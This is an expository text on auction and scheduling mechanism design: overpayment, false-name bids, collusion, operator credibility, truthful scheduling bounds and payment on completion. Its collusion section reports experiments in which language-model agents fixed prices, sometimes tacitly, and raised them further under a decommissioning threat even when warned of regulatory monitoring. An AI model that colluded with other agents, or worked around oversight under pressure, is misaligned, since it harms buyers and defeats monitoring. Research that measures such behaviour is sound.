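In the first version of the example, the buyer pays 13 for work that costs 9. The extra 4, which *VCG Auction Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* (2013) calls the overpayment, is the sum of the two winners' profits. The overpayment can be far larger when agents have to work as a team.

*Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) gives a simple example. A buyer wants a path between two points in a network. One path is a single link that costs its owner 1. The other is a chain of n links, each with a different owner and a cost of zero. VCG picks the chain. If any link in it were missing, the buyer would need the direct link at a cost of 1, so each owner in the chain is paid the whole saving of 1, even though it takes all of them to produce it. With 100 links, the buyer pays 100 for a path that the direct link's owner could have supplied at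 a cost of 1.

If the buyer instead paid the winners their own bids, the chain's owners couldn't charge much more than 1 in total, since a higher total would lose to the direct link. *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (2009) measures overpayment against roughly what the buyer would pay in the most expensive equilibrium of such an auction. By that standard, VCG overpays by a factor of n here.

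Changing the payment rule can reduce overpayment only so far. One common measure is the ratio of the buyer's total payment to the cost of the best alternative path that shares no link with the winning one. According to *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, this ratio can reach n under VCG and a large class of other strategy-proof mechanisms, where n is the number of links in the cheapest path. It can reach n/2 under every strategy-proof mechanism, so some overpayment is unavoidable if agents are to gain nothing by misreporting.

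The computer scientist Yaron Singer introduced *budget-feasible mechanisms* in 2010 for buyers who have a fixed budget and can't accept an open-ended bill. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) describes the problem as one in which each seller offers one item and the buyer wants the most valuable set it can get. The mechanism must be strategy-proof and individually rational, run in reasonable time and never spend more than the budget.

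Suppose four agents offer equally useful services at costs of 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the buyer has 12 to spend. A buyer who knew the costs could hire the three cheapest agents for 10. VCG would pay each of those three 8, because the fourth agent, whose cost is 8, would replace any of them. The total would be 24.

A falling-price auction can keep to the budget. The price starts at 12 and drops until the buyer can afford to pay it to every agent still in the auction. The fourth agent leaves when the price falls below 8, but three agents at nearly 8 each are still too expensive. The third leaves when the price falls below 5. The buyer can afford the remaining two at about 5 each, so it hires them for about 10 in total. As in the falling-price auction for one task, an agent only has to stay in until the price falls below its cost.

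The buyer gets two services instead of three. When all services are equally useful, this rule always gets the buyer at least half as many as it could have bought if it had known the costs. Suppose a buyer who knew the costs could afford m agents, with m even. Each agent in the cheaper half must cost at most the budget divided by m/2. Otherwise, every agent in the more expensive half would also cost more than that, and together they would exceed the budget. So at least m/2 agents are still in at that price, and once only m/2 remain, the buyer can afford them all.

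When services differ in value, the guarantees are weaker. If the value of a group is the sum of its members' values, *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) puts the best guarantee for a randomised mechanism at one half of the value an informed buyer could get, and a known deterministic mechanism guarantees one third. An extra agent often adds less value when the buyer has already hired others, for example when two agents gather overlapping data. For this case, *Compensation Design* (2026) cites a 2025 auction that guarantees at least 1/3.798 of the best value, or about 26 per cent.

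These guarantees apply to the value of what the buyer gets, before subtracting what it pays. *From Welfare to Utility* shows that if the buyer has no prior information about costs, no mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value net of payments.

### One agent under two names

VCG treats each name as a separate agent. Suppose agent A can do each of two tasks for 4, while agent C offers only to do both together, for 10. If A bids under one name, it wins both tasks at a total cost of 8 and is paid 10, because the tasks would cost 10 without it.

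Now A registers under two names and offers to do one task for 4 under each. If either offer were missing, the other would cover only half the work, so the buyer would have to turn to C. A therefore receives 10 − 4 = 6 under each name. It collects 12 in total for the same work, and its profit doubles from 2 to 4. This is like the chain of links, except that one agent owns every link. If C offered n tasks as a package and A could do all of them more cheaply, registering under n names would multiply A's profit by n.

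False names can also let an agent win work that another agent could do at lower cost. Suppose A's true cost is 6 per task, while C can do the pair for 10. If A were honest, C would do both tasks and receive 12. But A can enter under two names and bid 1 for one task under each. It then receives 10 − 1 = 9 under each name, or 18 in total, for work that costs it 12. The buyer pays 18 instead of 12, and the real cost of the work rises from 10 to 12. Underbidding would lose A money if it used only one name, but with two names, each low bid raises the payment to the other.

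Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, analysed the problem for auctions that sell several goods at once. They call a protocol *false-name-proof* if reporting one's true type under a single name is a dominant strategy, even for a participant who could use several names. VCG fails this test, and they proved that every other efficient protocol fails it too. Their argument also works for buying tasks:

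- Suppose A can do only task 1, for 4, and D can do only task 2, for 4, while C offers the pair for 10. An efficient protocol hires A and D. A would still win if it reported any cost below 6, and the protocol can't pay an agent less than it reports. So A must receive at least 6, or it would gain by exaggerating, and the same goes for D.
- Now replace A and D with a single agent, E, that can do both tasks for 4 each. By posing as A and D, E could collect at least 12. A false-name-proof protocol must therefore pay E at least 12 under its own name.
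- Finally, suppose E's true cost is 5.5 per task. The pair costs E 11, so an efficient protocol gives it to C. But E can report a cost of 4 per task, win the work and receive at least 12. Lying pays, so the protocol isn't strategy-proof.

Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is safe from false names if an extra participant never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it. This condition on groups has the same form as concavity in the task-swapping model. The two names above violate the condition on groups, because adding A's first name saves nothing when only C is present but saves 2 when A's second name is also present. In the opening example, each agent's costs added up, so a second name could only compete with the first and lower its payment. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives another sufficient condition, that the other bidders, taken together,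 value an extra item less the more items they already have.

When no such condition holds, a false-name-proof protocol has to give up some efficiency. The simplest option is to auction all the tasks as a single job, so that an agent can't split them among several names. In the opening example, where an agent's cost for both tasks is the sum of its costs for each, this would give both tasks to B at a cost of 11 instead of 9. Yokoo and colleagues had already proposed a more flexible protocol in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), which achieved more total value in simulations than selling everything in one bundle.

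The loss can still be severe. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best total value. With nine items, the guarantee is at most one fifth. The same paper notes that VCG may do reasonably well even when bidders use false names, at least if they know one another's values and settle into a stable pattern of bids. An operator who cares mainly about efficiency might therefore prefer VCG to a protocol that removes the incentive to use false names.

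### When a new identity costs almost nothing

A software agent may need only a new cryptographic key to create a second identity, while a human contractor may need forged documents or a shell company. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that classical guarantees apply to each reported identity, so they fail when one principal can create as many identities as it likes. Computer scientists call exploiting multiple identities in this way a *Sybil attack*.

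Early agent platforms suggest that it is hard to tell how many principals are behind the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which had more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026. On Ethereum, one of the three blockchains they covered, 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of the agents.

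Concentrated ownership isn't in itself evidence of fraud, since some platforms register agents on behalf of many users. The ratings are more troubling, because Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of false identities. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents. These figures show that false identities are cheap enough to use in bulk, but because they concern ratings, they don't show that agents place false-name bids for tasks.

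Checking that each participant is a distinct person works less well for software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are independent. It suggests looking at model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits. A fee for each identity deters false names only if it exceeds what the extra name would earn. In the first example, a second name was worth 2 to A, so a fee above 2 would have removed the incentive. But the gain from a false name grows with the value of the work, and honest agents have to pay the fee too.

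*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest agents can lose to a group of false identities, regardless of the group's size. In the paper's tests, the limit held against 10,000 false identities. The protocol governs which providers an agent may pay, so it would limit losses from a fake supplier but would not make a VCG auction false-name-proof.

### Agents that coordinate their reports

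Two agents with different owners can do anything that one agent can do under two names. As in the one-task auction, one of them can also inflate the other's payment. In the opening example, if B reports 8 for task 1 instead of 6, A's payment rises from 6 to 8, while B's task and payment stay the same. They can't push A's payment higher unless C joins them, because C's cost is 8.

Agents can sometimes profit from misreporting together without sharing money. Suppose C offers a pair of tasks for 10, while A can do only the first and D only the second, each at a true cost of 6. If A and D bid honestly, C wins both tasks. If they both bid 1, each receives 9 and makes a profit of 3. Neither could profit by underbidding alone, because if only A bids 1, it wins but receives 4, which is less than its cost.

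Preventing false names doesn't prevent collusion. Yokoo and colleagues describe a sale of two goods in which VCG is false-name-proof. If two bidders are honest, each wins one good, pays 8 and gains 2. If both pretend to want only the good they will win, each pays nothing and gains 10. Conversely, a buyer could offer a fixed price and choose at random among the agents willing to work for it. Colluding agents couldn't change the price, but an agent could improve its chances by entering under several names.

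Collusion is common among human bidders. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) quotes an auctioneer who, in 40 years, had never attended an auction without a ring of colluding bidders. Language-model agents may collude too, and researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade for 30 rounds. Each item was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. The models' instructions didn't suggest collusion. Sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 traded at an average price of 90.52 when they could message one another and 87.71 when they couldn't. The difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlap, and the sellers who could message one another earned less in total because they made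 fewer trades.

Pressure had a clearer effect. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to 96.26. A warning alone that a regulator was monitoring messages lowered the price to 86.24. When sellers received both messages, the price was 96.16, so the warning had almost no effect when the agents were also under pressure to make money.

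Agents can also coordinate without talking. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models decided when to accept payouts that a platform posted in repeated auctions. Prices rose above the competitive level when there were few bidders and returned to it as the number grew. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, compared 13 models in simulated auctions. The share of games with strong signs of price-fixing ranged from 19 per cent for a version of Grok 3 to 75 per cent for Grok 4. The model that scored the games, o3, was also one of the models compared, so the ranking is only suggestive.

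Small changes in instructions can greatly affect how agents bid. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should drive profit to almost nothing, and it did when the prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often. Each agent's average profit was then 0.6 per cent of the item's value. When the prompt mentioned instead that lower bids mean lower payments, it was 11.5 per cent. These auctions date from March 2024, but Fish and colleagues repeated a related experiment on shop prices with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

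Using different models may not solve the problem. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), another study of pricing, found that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion.

None of this measures how readily agents would collude under VCG, where an agent needs a partner to profit from lying. In double auctions and auctions where bidders pay their own bids, even an agent acting alone has a reason to misstate its value. A buyer can limit the damage from collusion by setting a maximum price before it sees any reports. If it refuses to pay more than 7 for task 1 in the opening example, B's lie raises A's payment by only 1.

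### An operator that cheats unseen

A dishonest buyer can invent rival bids under VCG, just as it can in the sealed-bid auction for one task. In the opening example, it could pay 9.20 instead of 13 by claiming next-best offers of 4.10 for task 1 and 5.10 for task 2. Agent A knows only its own report, task and payment, which are consistent with an honest rival whose cost is 4.10.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call such a deviation *safe*, because everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is *credible* if the operator does at least as well by following the rules as by making any safe deviation. They assume that the operator communicates with each participant privately, an assumption that fits many online markets. They quote a trade newsletter's account of advertising exchanges that raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. An intermediary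 can cheat similarly by quoting the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeping the difference.

They proved that an auction can have any two of the properties below, but not all three, if only winners pay and the auction earns the seller as much as possible on average. Their model assumes that bidders have independent private values that follow the same distribution.

| Format | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
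|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open auction with a rising price | No | Yes | Yes |

Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the winner's payment depends on the other bids, but an operator that collects all the bids before announcing the payment can misstate those bids. By contrast, a bidder that pays its own bid can check the bill itself.

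An open auction avoids the conflict because the operator learns about the bids gradually and takes a risk if it cheats. Suppose a buyer runs the auction for a job worth 100 to it, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The buyer's best opening price is 50. The price falls, and at 40 only A is left. If the buyer stops there, as the rules require, it gains 60. If it pretends that a rival is still in and lowers the price to 30, it gains 70 if A stays, but A has a one-in-four chance of having a cost above 30 and leaving. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 52.5, so the buyer does better by following the rules.

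Cheating is likely to be a bigger problem where bidders submit sealed bids online and operators have little reputation to lose, according to *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021). Many markets for software agents would fit that description. If an open auction would take too long, an operator can let winners pay their own bids and accept some inefficiency. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/e², or about 86 per cent, of the best total value when bidders' values are independent. The bound improves if the strongest few bidders have similar values.

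Even the pay-your-bid auction isn't always credible. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that a seller with private information about its own costs may have a reason to cheat in the revenue-maximising version. The open rising-price auction remains credible in their model.

Akbarpour and Li's result depends on private communication. If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the operator would have nothing to misreport. Cryptography can have a similar effect if bidders publish encrypted bids and reveal them only after bidding closes, because the operator then can't invent a rival bid after seeing the real ones. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes recent work in which auctions of this kind achieve all three properties, given certain assumptions about how bidders' values are distributed.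 The result extends to some auctions with several winners, such as those in which any ten bidders can win, but fails for more complicated restrictions on who can win together.

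## Finishing all the tasks as early as possible

VCG minimises total cost, so it may give all the work to one agent. A buyer with a deadline cares more about the *makespan*, the time at which the last agent finishes. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) asked how small a strategy-proof mechanism can make the makespan.

In their model, n agents divide a list of tasks. Agent i needs time t_ij for task j, and only agent i knows its own times. These times need not follow any pattern, so an agent may be fast at one task and slow at another. The agents work in parallel, each doing its own tasks one after another. An agent's cost is the total time it spends working.

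If the times were public, a fast algorithm could always find a schedule with at most twice the smallest possible makespan. Any larger loss therefore comes from the agents' incentives, not from the difficulty of the calculation.

### A separate auction for each task

Nisan and Ronen's mechanism gives each task to the agent that reports the shortest time for it, and pays that agent an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. This is VCG for agents whose total time is the sum of their times for each task, so it is strategy-proof.

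Auctioning each task separately can also be very slow. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten agents, and agent 1 needs 60 minutes for each task while the others need 61. Agent 1 wins all ten auctions and finishes after 600 minutes. If each agent did one task, they would all be done in 61. The auctions save nine minutes of total work but delay the finish by nearly nine hours. As agent 1's lead shrinks towards zero, the ratio between the two finishing times approaches 10. With n agents and n tasks, it approaches n.

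The ratio never exceeds n. Let W be the sum of the shortest times for the tasks. Under the auctions, the agents work for W in total, so no agent works for longer than W. Under any schedule, they work for at least W in total, so at least one of the n agents works for W/n or more.

### The monotonicity condition

A case with two agents and four tasks shows that no payments can make the best schedule strategy-proof. Agent 2 needs 10 minutes for each task, and agent 1 has one of two types, X or Y.

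| Minutes needed | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 1, type Y | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If agent 1 is of type X, the best schedule takes 20 minutes and gives each agent two tasks. Suppose agent 1 gets tasks 1 and 2. If agent 1 is of type Y, the best schedule takes 13 minutes and gives it tasks 1 and 2 and one of the others, say task 3.

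Let d be the extra payment that agent 1 receives for doing task 3 as well. An agent of type X could report Y and do task 3 in 10 minutes, so d must be at most 10 to deter it. An agent of type Y could report X and avoid 11 minutes of work, so d must be at least 11. No payment meets both conditions.

The same comparison works for any two types. Suppose an agent gets the set of tasks A when it reports the times t, and the set A′ when it reports t′, while the other agents' reports stay the same. Write t(A) for the time that an agent of type t needs for the set A, and p(A) for the payment. Honesty is best for both types only if

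p(A) − t(A) ≥ p(A′) − t(A′) and p(A′) − t′(A′) ≥ p(A) − t′(A).

Adding these inequalities removes the payments and leaves

t(A) + t′(A′) ≤ t(A′) + t′(A).

This condition is called *weak monotonicity*. In the example, the left side is 20 + 13 = 33 and the right side is 30 + 2 = 32, so the best schedule violates it. For a single task, the condition means that an agent can't win the task by reporting a longer time.

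Every strategy-proof allocation rule must satisfy weak monotonicity. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács note in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) that the converse also holds in this scheduling problem, so any rule that satisfies the condition can be made strategy-proof with suitable payments. A designer can therefore look for a good monotone rule and work out the payments afterwards.

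### From a factor of 2 to a factor of n

The table also leads to Nisan and Ronen's first lower bound. When agent 1 changes from X to Y, it becomes faster at the tasks it already has and slower at the others. Monotonicity then forces the mechanism to keep the same allocation, so agent 2 still needs 20 minutes for tasks 3 and 4. As type Y's times move from 1 and 11 minutes toward 0 and 10, the length of the best schedule approaches 10 minutes and the ratio approaches 2.

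Dividing the tasks differently for type X doesn't bring the ratio below 2. If a mechanism gives one agent all four tasks, they take twice as long as necessary. If it divides them three to one, a similar change in the times again leads to a ratio of 2. So no strategy-proof mechanism that is deterministic, meaning it doesn't toss coins, can guarantee a ratio below 2. With two agents, the separate auctions guarantee a ratio of 2. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that with n agents, no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n.

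By 2007, researchers had raised the lower bound to 2.41 and then 2.61, where it stayed for over a decade. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças, 2020) raised it to about 2.755, and *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) raised it to 3. For a hundred agents, the best possible guarantee could still have been anywhere between 3 and 100.

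Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then proved a bound of 1 + √(n − 1) in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020). It was the first bound to grow with the number of agents, and for a hundred agents it is about 11. Their 2023 paper proved the full conjecture, that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee than the separate auctions, even with unlimited computing time.

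### How the proof works

The proof uses tasks that only two agents can do in a reasonable time. Suppose i and j are the two agents for one such task, and j needs time z for it. With all other reports fixed, monotonicity implies that i gets the task if its time is below some threshold, and j gets it if i's time is above that threshold. A mechanism that favours j might set i's threshold at z/2. Then j gets the task whenever its time is less than twice i's, so j's threshold is twice i's time.

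In general, the two agents' thresholds are inverse functions of each other. By Young's inequality, the areas under the two curves between 0 and a add up to at least a². So the average threshold, taken over both agents and all times z from 0 to a, is at least the average of z, which is a/2. A mechanism can therefore lower one agent's thresholds only by raising the other's.

Christodoulou and colleagues use this to build a bad case for any given mechanism.

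1. They place a very large number of tasks between every pair of agents. For each task, one of the two agents needs no time at all, so the best makespan is zero.
2. Because the thresholds are at least z on average, there is some agent, the *root*, and some time z such that the root's thresholds against the n − 1 others add up to at least about (n − 1)z. They pick one task between the root and each other agent, where the root needs no time and the other agent needs z.
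3. They raise the root's times for these tasks to just below its thresholds. The root still gets all of them and now works for about (n − 1)z. The other agents could have done one each and finished in z.
4. They add a task that only the root can do, which takes z. The root now works for about nz, while the best schedule still takes only about z.

With three agents, for example, the root's thresholds might be 0.5z and 1.5z. The root then does 2z of work that the other two could have done, plus z of its own.

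It is hard to show that the root keeps all its tasks in step 3. Each threshold applies when the root's other times stay at zero, and the root could lose some tasks if several of its times rise together. To rule this out, the proof relies on a complete description of strategy-proof mechanisms for two agents and two tasks. Apart from minor exceptions, such a mechanism either treats the tasks independently or minimises a weighted version of total cost. Christodoulou and colleagues use this description to show that when there are enough tasks between each pair, the root keeps all its tasks for at least one choice of tasks in step 2.

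### Tossing coins

Randomisation can roughly halve the worst-case ratio. A randomised mechanism is *universally truthful* if it chooses at random among strategy-proof mechanisms without looking at the reports, so honesty is best even for an agent that knows the random choice in advance. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if honesty maximises an agent's average profit over the random choices, whatever the others report. This guarantee is weaker because it assumes that agents don't mind risk.

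Nisan and Ronen designed a universally truthful mechanism for two agents, meaning that neither gains by misreporting, however the mechanism's coin flips land. For each task, a fair coin flip makes one agent the favourite. If the favourite's reported time is at most 4/3 of the other agent's, the favourite gets the task and is paid 4/3 of the other agent's reported time. Otherwise, the other agent gets the task and is paid 3/4 of the favourite's reported time. On average, the time to finish all the tasks is at most 7/4 of the minimum possible, while the best guarantee from a deterministic truthful mechanism is twice the minimum.

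With more agents, a mechanism can assign each task at random, giving each agent a chance inversely proportional to the square of its reported time. If two agents report 1 hour and 2 hours, their chances are 4/5 and 1/5. In the earlier example with ten agents, each agent would have about a one-in-ten chance of getting each task. The busiest agent would usually get two or three tasks, so the work would take two or three hours instead of ten.

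If tasks can be split, the mechanism can turn these chances into shares. *Mechanism design* (Koutsoupias, 2024) gives the mechanism's ratio as (n + 1)/2. With whole tasks, one agent may receive several by chance, so the expected makespan can be higher than any agent's average load. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a universally truthful version with a ratio of n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n. This version multiplies the square of each reported time by a random number and gives the task to the agent with the lowest product, ignoring agents that are more than twice as slow as the fastest. It pays the winner an amount equal to the longest time that agent could have reported and still won.

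At that point it was still possible that some other randomised mechanism had a ratio that didn't grow with n, because the best lower bound that applied to all of them was 2 − 1/n. Three papers ruled this out in November 2026 by proving that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can have a ratio below (n + 1)/2. They are *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) and *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Yunpeng Li, 2026). Universally truthful mechanisms are also truthful in expectation, so the bound covers them too. Anastasiadis and colleagues developed their proof with help from AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6.

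The bad case again has a root, which is the only agent that can do one of the tasks and which shares one further task with each of the n − 1 other agents. Each task takes an hour for any agent that can do it, so the best schedule gives everyone one task and takes an hour. A mechanism that handles each task separately and treats agents alike gives each shared task to the root half the time, because the two agents that can do it are equally fast. The root then works for an average of 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

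Yunpeng Li shows that allocating all the tasks jointly, for example by giving an overloaded root fewer of the shared ones, does not improve the guarantee. For any mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a finite ratio, there is an allocation rule with the same guarantee in which an agent's chance of getting a task depends only on the times reported for that task.

Li also found mechanisms that match the bound for three agents and for seven or more. These mechanisms correlate the random assignments so that one agent is less likely to get too many tasks. The best possible ratios are now as follows.

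| Number of agents | Deterministic | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | Between 3 and 3.28 |
| 6 | 6 | Between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| n, if 7 or more | n | (n + 1)/2 |

### Agents that differ only in speed

The problem becomes much easier if the size of every task is public and each agent's only private information is its speed. This might describe computers that run the same kind of job at different rates, but not agents with different specialities.

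Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, proved that an allocation rule can be made strategy-proof in this setting exactly when an agent never gets more work by reporting a higher cost per unit. If w(b) is the amount of work that an agent gets when it reports a unit cost of b, the payment must be

h + b·w(b) − ∫₀ᵇ w(u) du,

where h may depend only on the other agents' reports. With a single task of size 1 and a lowest rival bid of p, setting h = p gives the winner p and the losers nothing, which is the second-lowest-bid rule.

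Choosing the schedule with the smallest makespan passes this test if the mechanism breaks ties in a fixed order. Suppose an agent reports a lower speed. If the old schedule would still finish as early as before, it is still the best, and the mechanism keeps it. Otherwise, the old schedule now ends when this agent finishes its old workload. The new schedule ends no later, so it can't give the agent more work than before.

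Finding the best schedule may take an impractical amount of computing time. *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines* (Christodoulou and Kovács, 2009) gives a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism that comes as close to the smallest makespan as the designer likes. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Other ways around the bound

Other restrictions on the agents' times help too. If each time is either a known low value or a known high one, a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a ratio of 2, but none can guarantee a ratio below 1.1.

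A ratio of 2 is also possible if one central agent can do any task and each of the others can do only one task, different for each agent. VCG has a ratio of n − 1 in this case. Koutsoupias describes a mechanism that chooses the central agent's tasks to minimise its total time plus the longest time that any other agent needs. The makespan is the larger of these two times, and their sum is at most twice the larger, so the mechanism takes at most twice as long as the best schedule. The central agent does best by reporting honestly for the same reason as under VCG, which is that the mechanism minimises that agent's own cost plus a term that doesn't depend on its report.

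The bound of n is also for the worst case, which may be rare. Anastasiadis and colleagues report that VCG's ratio grows far more slowly than n when times are random and meet certain assumptions of independence and symmetry. They also describe a mechanism that uses predictions of the agents' times. Its ratio stays below a constant if the predictions are accurate, and is at worst proportional to n if they are wrong.

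All these mechanisms set payments from the agents' reports alone. Nisan and Ronen showed that a mechanism can achieve the smallest makespan, with no restriction on the agents' times, if payments can also depend on how long each task actually took.

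## Agents that may fail: paying on completion

The mechanisms so far assume that an agent finishes every task it wins. But agents sometimes fail, and they may know better than the buyer how likely they are to fail. For each task, an agent's type therefore consists of its probability of success and the cost of attempting the task, which it bears whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose a success is worth 100 to the buyer and a failure is worth nothing. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 30, and agent B succeeds with probability 0.7 at a cost of 20. Hiring A produces an average surplus of 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60, while hiring B produces 50, so the efficient choice is A. A buyer who asked only about costs would hire B, and would even hire an agent that never succeeds if its cost were low enough.

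### Why fixed payments reward overclaiming

The buyer could ask for both numbers, hire the agent with the highest reported surplus and apply the VCG formula, counting its own benefit along with the agents' costs. The winner then receives the benefit it claims it will bring, minus the next-best agent's reported surplus. If both agents are honest, A receives 90 − 50 = 40 and makes a profit of 10.

Now B claims a success probability of 0.95. Its reported surplus rises to 75, so it wins and receives 95 − 60 = 35. The work costs B 20, so the lie earns it a profit of 15.

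Porter, Ronen and colleagues explain in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008) why the usual proof for VCG no longer holds here. The value of an allocation to the buyer now depends on the winner's true type, but the payment formula takes that value from the winner's own report. In this example, each extra percentage point of success probability the winner claims adds 1 to its payment. Every agent would therefore claim that it was certain to succeed, and the buyer would again choose on cost alone.

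A flat fee for each success doesn't solve the problem. With a fee of 40, B would expect to make 0.7 × 40 − 20 = 8 from the job, so it would still claim whatever probability it needed to win.

### Replacing the claim with the result

Porter and colleagues' solution is to base the winner's payment on whether it succeeds, rather than on its claimed probability of success. Let V be the value of a success, and let h be the highest surplus that any other agent reports, or zero if none reports a positive one. The winner receives V − h if it succeeds and pays h if it fails.

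An honest A receives 50 on success and pays 50 on failure. Its average profit is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 − 30 = 10, as before. But if B wins by claiming 0.95, it receives 40 on success and pays 60 on failure, so it loses 10 on average.

| | Both honest, A wins | B claims 0.95, payment fixed in advance | B claims 0.95, payment on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit | 10 | 15 | −10 |
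| Buyer's average gain | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| Total surplus | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The general proof is short. If an agent's true probability is p and its true cost is c, its average profit from winning is

p(V − h) − (1 − p)h − c = pV − c − h.

As with the second-lowest-bid rule, the agent's own report decides only whether it wins, and an honest agent wins exactly when its true surplus, pV − c, is above h. So the mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient, and an honest agent never loses money on average.

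In effect, the winner buys the job for h and keeps the whole value of a success. The buyer gains 50 from an honest A whether A succeeds or fails, so A bears all the risk. This gives A a reason to work hard, since an attempt costs it 30 and raises its payment by 90 on average. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results therefore also hold when agents can fail on purpose.

When the values of several tasks add up, the buyer can apply the rule to each task separately. In Porter and colleagues' example, a contractor on a project worth 300 receives 170 if it succeeds and pays 130 if it fails. If the tasks are valuable only together, the rule is still strategy-proof, but it overpays teams as VCG overpaid the chain of links, and the buyer may lose money. For example, if two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing separately, and each has only one agent that can do it, at no cost, the buyer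 pays 6. Porter and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational mechanism can rule out such losses.

### When nobody can check the result

If the buyer can't tell success from failure, it has to fix payments in advance, and overclaiming becomes profitable again. An imperfect check may not prevent this. Suppose the buyer's test passes every good result but also half of the bad ones. Payments then depend on passing the test, which B does with probability 0.85, more often than it completes the task. By claiming 0.95, B makes 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 60 − 20 = 5 on average.

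The buyer shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a task succeeded. If it reports one of B's successes as a failure, it collects 60 instead of paying 40, and it may also keep the work. The two payments always differ by V, the full value of the task, so the buyer gains that much by misreporting a success. A test that both sides agree on in advance, and that neither controls, removes this incentive.

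### When agents can't afford a fine

An honest A makes 20 nine times out of ten and loses 80 the rest of the time. The proof assumes that A cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse agent might avoid this gamble by understating its chance of success.

An agent that can avoid paying its fines has an incentive to overclaim. If B keeps its 40 when it succeeds and disappears when it fails, overclaiming earns it 8 on average, just as under the flat fee. The buyer could demand a deposit of 60 before work starts, but this would exclude capable agents with little money. The buyer could also raise all payments until no agent ever owed anything, but Porter and colleagues warn that the payments would then be unacceptably high.

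Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study what a buyer can achieve without fines. In their model, the buyer pays only for success and cannot observe an agent's cost, success probability or effort. They define an agent's *critical value* as its cost divided by its probability of success. The agent finds the job worth attempting if the payment is at least this value, which is 33.3 for A's type and 28.6 for B's.

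Without fines, the buyer can no longer always allocate the task efficiently. Suppose an agent may be of A's type or B's, and a rival offers a surplus of 55. For efficiency, the buyer should hire the agent if it is of A's type and the rival otherwise. But A's type needs a payment of at least 33.3, which would give B's type a profit of at least 3.3, so B's type would pretend to be A's. To separate the types without paying agents it doesn't hire, the buyer needs a fine of at least 15 for failure. Bollini and colleagues prove more generally that, under success-only payments, an agent with a lower critical value must be at least as likely to get the task as the same agent with a higher one, even if the agent would produce more surplus with the higher one.

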